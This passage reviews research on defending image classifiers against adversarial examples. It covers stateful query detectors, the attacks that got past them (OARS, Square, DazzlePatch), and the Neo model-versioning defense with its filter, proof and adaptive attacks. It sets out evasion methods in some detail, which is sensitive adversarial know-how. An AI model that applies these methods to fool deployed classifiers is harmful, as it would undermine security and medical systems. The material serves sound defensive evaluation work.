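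In practice, the formula's ceiling is too high to rule out much unless the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures, and attacks use far less noise than that. Blacklight's hashes also violate the assumption about distances, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge. The trade-off they measured in Blacklight at realistic noise levels is more informative, and they found it in PIHA too. On ImageNet, both defenses did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps.

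The same paper partly supports Li and colleagues' argument about conflicting goals. When Hooda and colleagues used more noise to estimate gradients, the gradients were less useful for fooling the classifier. Spacing out the queries does hinder an attacker, but the OARS results show that the attack can often still succeed.

### Three detectors that stopped OARS

By 2025, papers on three new detectors had reported a 0% success rate for OARS. GWAD checks the differences between consecutive queries for the pattern that an attack's steps leave over a few hundred queries. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links similar queries into a network and evaluates the group as a whole. AdvQDet compares pictures using a neural network trained to give a picture and its altered copies nearly the same description. When it finds a match, it returns the answer already given for the earlier picture, so the attacker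 learns nothing new.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) got past all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They confirmed that OARS fails against AdvQDet, which let through only the first three of 700 queries. But the ordinary Square attack, which repaints random squares of the picture, got past GWAD. GWAD's developers had limited the total change to a picture, while Ali and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value. With that limit set at 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures according to their table, or 99.4% according to their text, but only 14.9% of the pictures also met GWAD's original limit. The fairer figure is the 63.8% success at a limit of 0.01, because nearly all of those pictures met both limits.

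The choice of distance also mattered for QPA. The Square attack succeeded on 1% of pictures when the total change was limited, and on 32.5% when the change to each pixel value was limited to 0.05. A stronger version reached 67.5% after five runs.

AdvQDet resisted attack best and required a new attack, DazzlePatch, which exploits AdvQDet's comparison of whole pictures. The attacker works on the centre of the picture and gives each query different surroundings, so the queries no longer look alike. The attacker restores the original surroundings only in the finished picture. Ali and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly on 200 ImageNet pictures, each time from a new random starting point, and raised the budget when progress stalled. They also tested AdvQDet with random cropping, which enlarges a random part of each picture, often cutting off the changed surroundings. Successes in the table are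 cumulative across runs.

| Runs so far | Budget | Success against AdvQDet | With random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

AdvQDet's developers used a budget of 0.05, so 39% is the figure to compare with their claim. Cropping helped at every stage, but an attacker with more queries recovered some of the loss, raising success in a single run from 11% to 17%. DazzlePatch also relies on scores, and Ali and colleagues have not tested it on services that return only labels. They did not test Blacklight either, so their results do not show whether random cropping would protect it from OARS.

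### Five checks for a stateful defense

Ali and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone who evaluates such a defense.

- Measure false positives, including on pictures of different things that look alike. At its looser setting, AdvQDet matched 91% of signs for a speed limit of 30 to a different kind of sign. At its stricter setting it still matched 32%. Since AdvQDet repeats an earlier answer, each of these false alarms could give a harmless user the wrong label.
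- Limit the largest change to any pixel value as well as the total change. Li and colleagues used both measures for Blacklight, depending on the attack.
- Restart the attack from new random starting points. With daily resets, 22 runs would take about three weeks. The Blacklight team's three-year estimate covers only attackers who resume the same search after every reset.
- Try several realistic budgets. Li and colleagues did this, and it exposed the drop in detection to 40%.
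- Design an attack for the particular defense. Blacklight's developers made several serious attempts. They used rejections to work out its settings and to decide when to pause an attack, but not to find a safe distance between queries.

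## How Neo replaces a leaked model and filters attacks built on it

### Why retraining is not enough

Blacklight can't stop an attacker who has stolen the model and submits only a finished adversarial image. The attacker may also find Blacklight's secret salt on the same server as the model. Once the weights have leaked, the owner needs a different classifier.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker can do with a deployed model's weights. Google had published the weights of Magika, which Gmail used to sort attachments by file type before scanning them for malware. The researchers fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file.

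Some model owners can't collect new data to train a replacement. The skin-lesion collection in the Neo experiments has only 10,015 images, and two medical sites took 20 years to gather them. Owners can retrain on the same data, but this gives little protection. When Shan and colleagues tested Neo without its filter, attacks built on leaked versions fooled the next version 86.6% of the time on average, even though Neo trains its versions to differ.

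The Neo paper measures recovery by the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many leaks an owner can recover from before attacks built on the leaked versions work again. A recovery counts if at most 20% of targeted attacks succeed. Suppose thieves take versions 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and attacks built on everything stolen so far succeed 4% of the time against version 2, 11% against version 3 and 26% against version 4. The owner has recovered from two leaks but not the third, so the NBR is 2.

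The 20% limit is generous to the defender, since an attacker needs only about five attempts per success. Shan and colleagues argue that classifiers for tasks such as CIFAR10 and ImageNet often mislabel close to 20% of ordinary pictures. But their own CIFAR10 classifier mislabels 8%, and an error an attacker can choose does more damage than a random one.

### Training versions with hidden data

The owner trains every model version from scratch, with the same network design and the same task data. The versions differ because the owner also trains each one on its own hidden data, which consists of unrelated pictures added under the existing labels. In the paper's example, the owner adds stop signs to one version's training pictures for a CIFAR10 label, such as "truck", and a different traffic sign to another version's. Both versions still recognise trucks, but their boundaries between labels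 differ in places where ordinary pictures seldom fall.

Training minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{task}}} \ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{x \in X^{l}_{\text{hidden}}} \ell(l, F(x)) .$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier $F$ gives the right label a high probability. The first sum covers the ordinary pictures with their true labels $y$, the second covers the hidden pictures assigned to each label $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the hidden pictures.

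Each version of the model needs a separate hidden set for every label. Shan and colleagues made these sets with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Theirs turned 512 numbers into a face, and similar lists gave similar faces. To make a hidden set, they picked a random list as the centre and generated faces from lists close to it. There are too many possible centres for an attacker to guess the right ones, even with a copy of the GAN.

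A network might represent the hidden faces separately from the ordinary pictures. An attacker could then attack only the ordinary part, where the versions are alike. To prevent this, an extra term in the training loss pulls the representations of the two kinds of picture together whenever they share a label.

When the owner discovers a breach, they replace the leaked version with a new one and add a filter. The filter contains every version leaked so far and runs each new input through all of them. The owner also moves the training data to a secure offline server.

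### The filter's rule

An attacker who optimises a picture on a leaked version usually makes that version almost certain of the wrong label. The new version may choose the same wrong label, but it tends to be less sure, and the filter looks for this gap. Suppose versions 1 to $i$ have leaked and version $i+1$ is in service. Neo takes the label $y_t$ that the new version gives to picture $x$ and computes

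$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j = 1, \dots, i} \left[ \ell(F_{i+1}(x), y_t) - \ell(F_j(x), y_t) \right] .$$

If $\Delta_{\max}(x)$ reaches the threshold $T_{i+1}$, the filter flags the picture as an attack. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model version assigns to the label, so it is zero when that probability is 1.

The following numbers are invented. Versions 1 and 2 of a skin-lesion classifier have leaked, version 3 is in service, and the threshold is 0.4. Version 3 labels both pictures "harmless mole". Each cell shows a version's probability for that label, followed by the loss.

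| Picture | Version 3 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Largest difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 90%, 0.11 | 92%, 0.08 | 88%, 0.13 | 0.02 | accepted |
| Attack built on versions 1 and 2 | 45%, 0.80 | 99.9%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.02 | 0.80 | flagged |

The difference cannot exceed the new version's loss. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter therefore accepts any picture, including an attack, if version 3 gives its label a probability above 67%.

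The owner sets the threshold by running harmless pictures through the filter. For a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is the value that 95% of them score below. The owner recalculates it after every leak. An attack that fails to fool the new version passes the filter, but the owner can still recognise it because the versions label it differently.

### The proved bound

Shan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss difference in a much simpler setting. Near the attacked picture, they replace each network with a straight line and measure loss as squared error. The leaked model $F$ and the new model $G$ have lines with the same slope, but one lies a distance $D$ above the other. If the attacker's picture misses the target value by $r$ on $F$, it misses by $r + D$ on $G$, and the loss difference is

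$$(r + D)^2 - r^2 = D(D + 2r) .$$

The attacker has optimised the picture on $F$, so $r^2$ is at most some small number $\gamma$. In the worst case $r = -\sqrt{\gamma}$, and the difference is still at least $D(D - 2\sqrt{\gamma})$. If every allowed value of $r$ is equally likely, the difference exceeds

$$T = D(D + 2\sqrt{\gamma} - 4\sqrt{\gamma}\, p)$$

with probability $p$. A larger shift between versions makes attacks easier to tell from harmless pictures, provided the versions still agree on the harmless ones.

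All of the attacker's possible pictures fail on $G$ only when $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma'} + \sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma'$ is the highest loss at which $G$ still returns the attacker's label. The theorem also includes the claim that attacks no longer transfer once $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma'} - \sqrt{\gamma}$, which is too strong because only some of the pictures fail between the two thresholds.

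The proof assumes the shift rather than deriving it from the hidden data. It also covers only one leaked model, but an attacker with several can look for pictures that work on all of them. The size of the gap in real networks has to be measured by experiment.

### Seven to ten recoveries

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of the model for each of four image classification tasks: CIFAR10, ImageNet, seven types of skin lesion, and the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. They used three white-box attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD); CW, which searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the model; and EAD, a variant of CW that measures the change differently.

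After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 98.9% at 1%. It did worse as the attacker collected more versions. On CIFAR10, $\Delta_{\max}$ for PGD attacks fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven. Nearly all these attacks made the leaked versions give the attacker's label a probability of 100%, so the new version's probability for that label must have risen from about 20% to 55%. The filter's success rate dropped to 81%.

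The table gives the average NBR at a 5% false positive rate. The team adapted alternatives for comparison, and the last column shows the best result any of them achieved against any of the three attacks.

| Task | PGD | CW | EAD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

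Most of the alternatives came from research on ensembles, groups of models trained so that an attack on one rarely works on the others. Shan and colleagues deployed the members one at a time. One of these methods, TRS, had an NBR below 1, but another reached 1.7, or 1.8 when each version used a different network design. Shan and colleagues write in their introduction that these methods have an NBR below 1, which doesn't match the 1.7 and 1.8 results. SAND Lab's honeypot defense, with a new trapdoor in every version, reached at most 1.6.

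Neo did better against CW and EAD than against PGD, and its NBR rose with the perturbation budget. A more thorough attack fits the leaked versions more closely, which makes the gap easier to detect. Blacklight did worse with large budgets.

The hidden data lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. False alarms are a bigger drawback. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Neo would wrongly flag about ten photos a day from a clinic that submits 200. Blacklight's rate on unrelated photos was below 0.5%. With no false alarms allowed, Neo could still recover from about four leaks.

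Every leak also makes the service slower. After seven leaks, the time to process an image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds for CIFAR10 and from 13 to 91 milliseconds for ImageNet. An owner can run the versions in parallel on several GPUs to reduce the delay.

### The team's adaptive attacks

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker the full method, the GAN, everything on the breached server and 10% of the training data. To get past the filter, the attacker must find pictures that fit the leaked versions less closely but still fool the new version. Shan and colleagues report seven adaptive attacks, but their text and table both cover eight.

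| What the attacker does | Effect on NBR | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Resizes the picture or blanks out pixels at each step | Down 0.4 to 1.0 | The pictures still fit the leaked versions closely |
| Uses a weaker search method | Stays at 6.2 or more | Under 12% transfer, except on CIFAR10 |
| Stops before the leaked versions are certain | Between down 0.8 and up 0.2 | Many of the pictures don't transfer |
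| Moves away from the best picture by the filter's threshold | Down less than 1 | 37% of those that transfer evade the filter, but under 36% transfer |
| Copies the internal activations of a picture with the wanted label | Not given | Under 32% transfer, and the filter catches 92% of those |
| Deletes some of the leaked weights and retrains | Falls to 5.5 | Deleting more weights stops the attacks from transferring |
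| Trains a substitute by querying the leaked versions | Down by up to 1.6 | The substitute resembles the leaked versions |
| Tries to remove the hidden data, then adds new hidden data | Down by up to 1.7, but up for skin lesions | The removal is incomplete |

The lowest NBR among these attacks was 5.4, for the last attack on CIFAR10. The typical drop is less than 1, according to the paper's introduction, but the three attacks that rebuild the leaked versions lowered NBR by more.

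The experiments leave out two obvious strategies. An attacker with several leaked versions could use one as a stand-in for the unknown replacement and practise getting past its filter. An attacker could also start with an adversarial image computed on a leaked version and improve it by querying the replacement. Shan and colleagues exclude query-based attacks because they considered existing defenses, citing Blacklight among them, to be reasonable protection. The OARS attacks have since made that assumption much weaker.

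Feng and colleagues published an adaptive attack on Blacklight, but no independent team appears to have done the same for Neo. Neo's figures against adaptive attackers still come from its developers' own attacks.

### What the owner has to get right

Neo does nothing until the owner notices the theft. Until then, the thief has the weights of the model in service, and ordinary white-box attacks on it work nearly every time. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption that owners will notice by pointing to intrusion detection, file access logs, and investigations that trace harmful decisions back to the model. A careful thief who rarely uses the model could still go unnoticed for a long time. Ding and colleagues also recommend training several versions in advance so that the owner can switch at once. These spares have to be stored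 away from the server, or the first thief will take them too.

Shan and colleagues assume that the thief does not obtain the hidden data or most of the training data. Neo protects an owner whose deployment server is breached, but a thief who gets into the training system could train versions just like the owner's. They also assume that nobody can easily get a very similar model elsewhere, which may not hold for a classifier adapted from a public model.

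The filter creates another security risk because it keeps every leaked version on the server. Someone who first breaks in after six leaks gets seven models, the six leaked versions and the current one. The NBR therefore limits the total number of leaks, even if a different attacker carries out each breach.

### Choosing the hidden data

Ding and colleagues, all at the University of Chicago, include three of Neo's developers but not Wenger or Shan. They kept the idea of hidden data but tried to make attacks transfer less often, so that the defense would depend less on the filter.

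The researchers start with a mathematical example in which each version of the model separates two classes with a straight line. With well-chosen hidden data, two versions can have no vulnerable region in common, so no attack transfers between them. If the hidden data is chosen at random, both hidden points fall on the same side half the time, which leaves a large overlap. Even with well-chosen data, the overlap grows as versions are added, because each new version has to avoid the weaknesses of all earlier ones.

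For real networks, Neo trains a pool of 50 candidate models. In each candidate, the hidden pictures for a label all produce nearly the same internal activations, which differ from those of the ordinary pictures. After a leak, the owner computes attacks on all the leaked versions, tries them on the remaining candidates and deploys the one that resists them best.

Attacks built on one leaked version transferred on average 19% of the time on CIFAR10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces. Combining leaked versions worked much better. After seven leaks, PGD attacks fooled the eighth CIFAR10 version 75.2% of the time, and adding Neo's filter reduced this to 22.5%.

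That is slightly above Neo's own limit of 20%, and Ding and colleagues report that Neo's randomly chosen hidden data did considerably worse with the same filter. So the original Neo probably failed before the seventh leak in their experiment, although Shan and colleagues had measured an average NBR of 7.1 for the same task and attack. The attack settings may have differed, but this experiment is the closest to a repeat of the Neo experiments, and it suggests that the published figure is somewhat optimistic.

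Training the pool takes a lot of computation. For skin lesions, one pass through the data for all 50 candidates takes 4.6 hours on a single graphics card, so the 50 passes that Shan and colleagues used for this task would take nearly ten days. Ding and colleagues did not test ImageNet because of the computation required.

### Repairing the model instead of replacing it

Shin, Yun and Bae (2026), in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, leave the leaked network almost unchanged and insert a small module near its input, instead of training a whole new version. The module learns to push the network's internal values for an altered picture back towards those for a clean one. After each leak, the owner resets the module and retrains it on attacks computed from the leaked model. The method has no filter, so the service doesn't reject any customers' pictures.

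Training a module is faster than retraining the whole network on adversarial examples. On one CIFAR10 network, a module trained on 5% of the data classified about 75% of attacked images correctly. Retraining the whole network reached 42% to 51% after one full pass through the data and took up to 30 passes to match the module.

Shin and colleagues also simulated an attacker who keeps up to 30 leaked models and combines them. When they trained the module on attacks that used the averaged gradients of all the leaked models, accuracy stayed stable through all 30 leaks. They call this a significant improvement over Neo, which they say withstood at most 8 to 10 leaks.

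The two numbers measure different things. Shin and colleagues counted how many attacked pictures the network still labeled correctly, while Neo's NBR depends on how often an attacker gets a chosen label. They took Neo's figure from the 2022 paper instead of running Neo against their own attacks. They tested repeated leaks only on CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, so it is unknown whether the module would last as long on faces or medical images.
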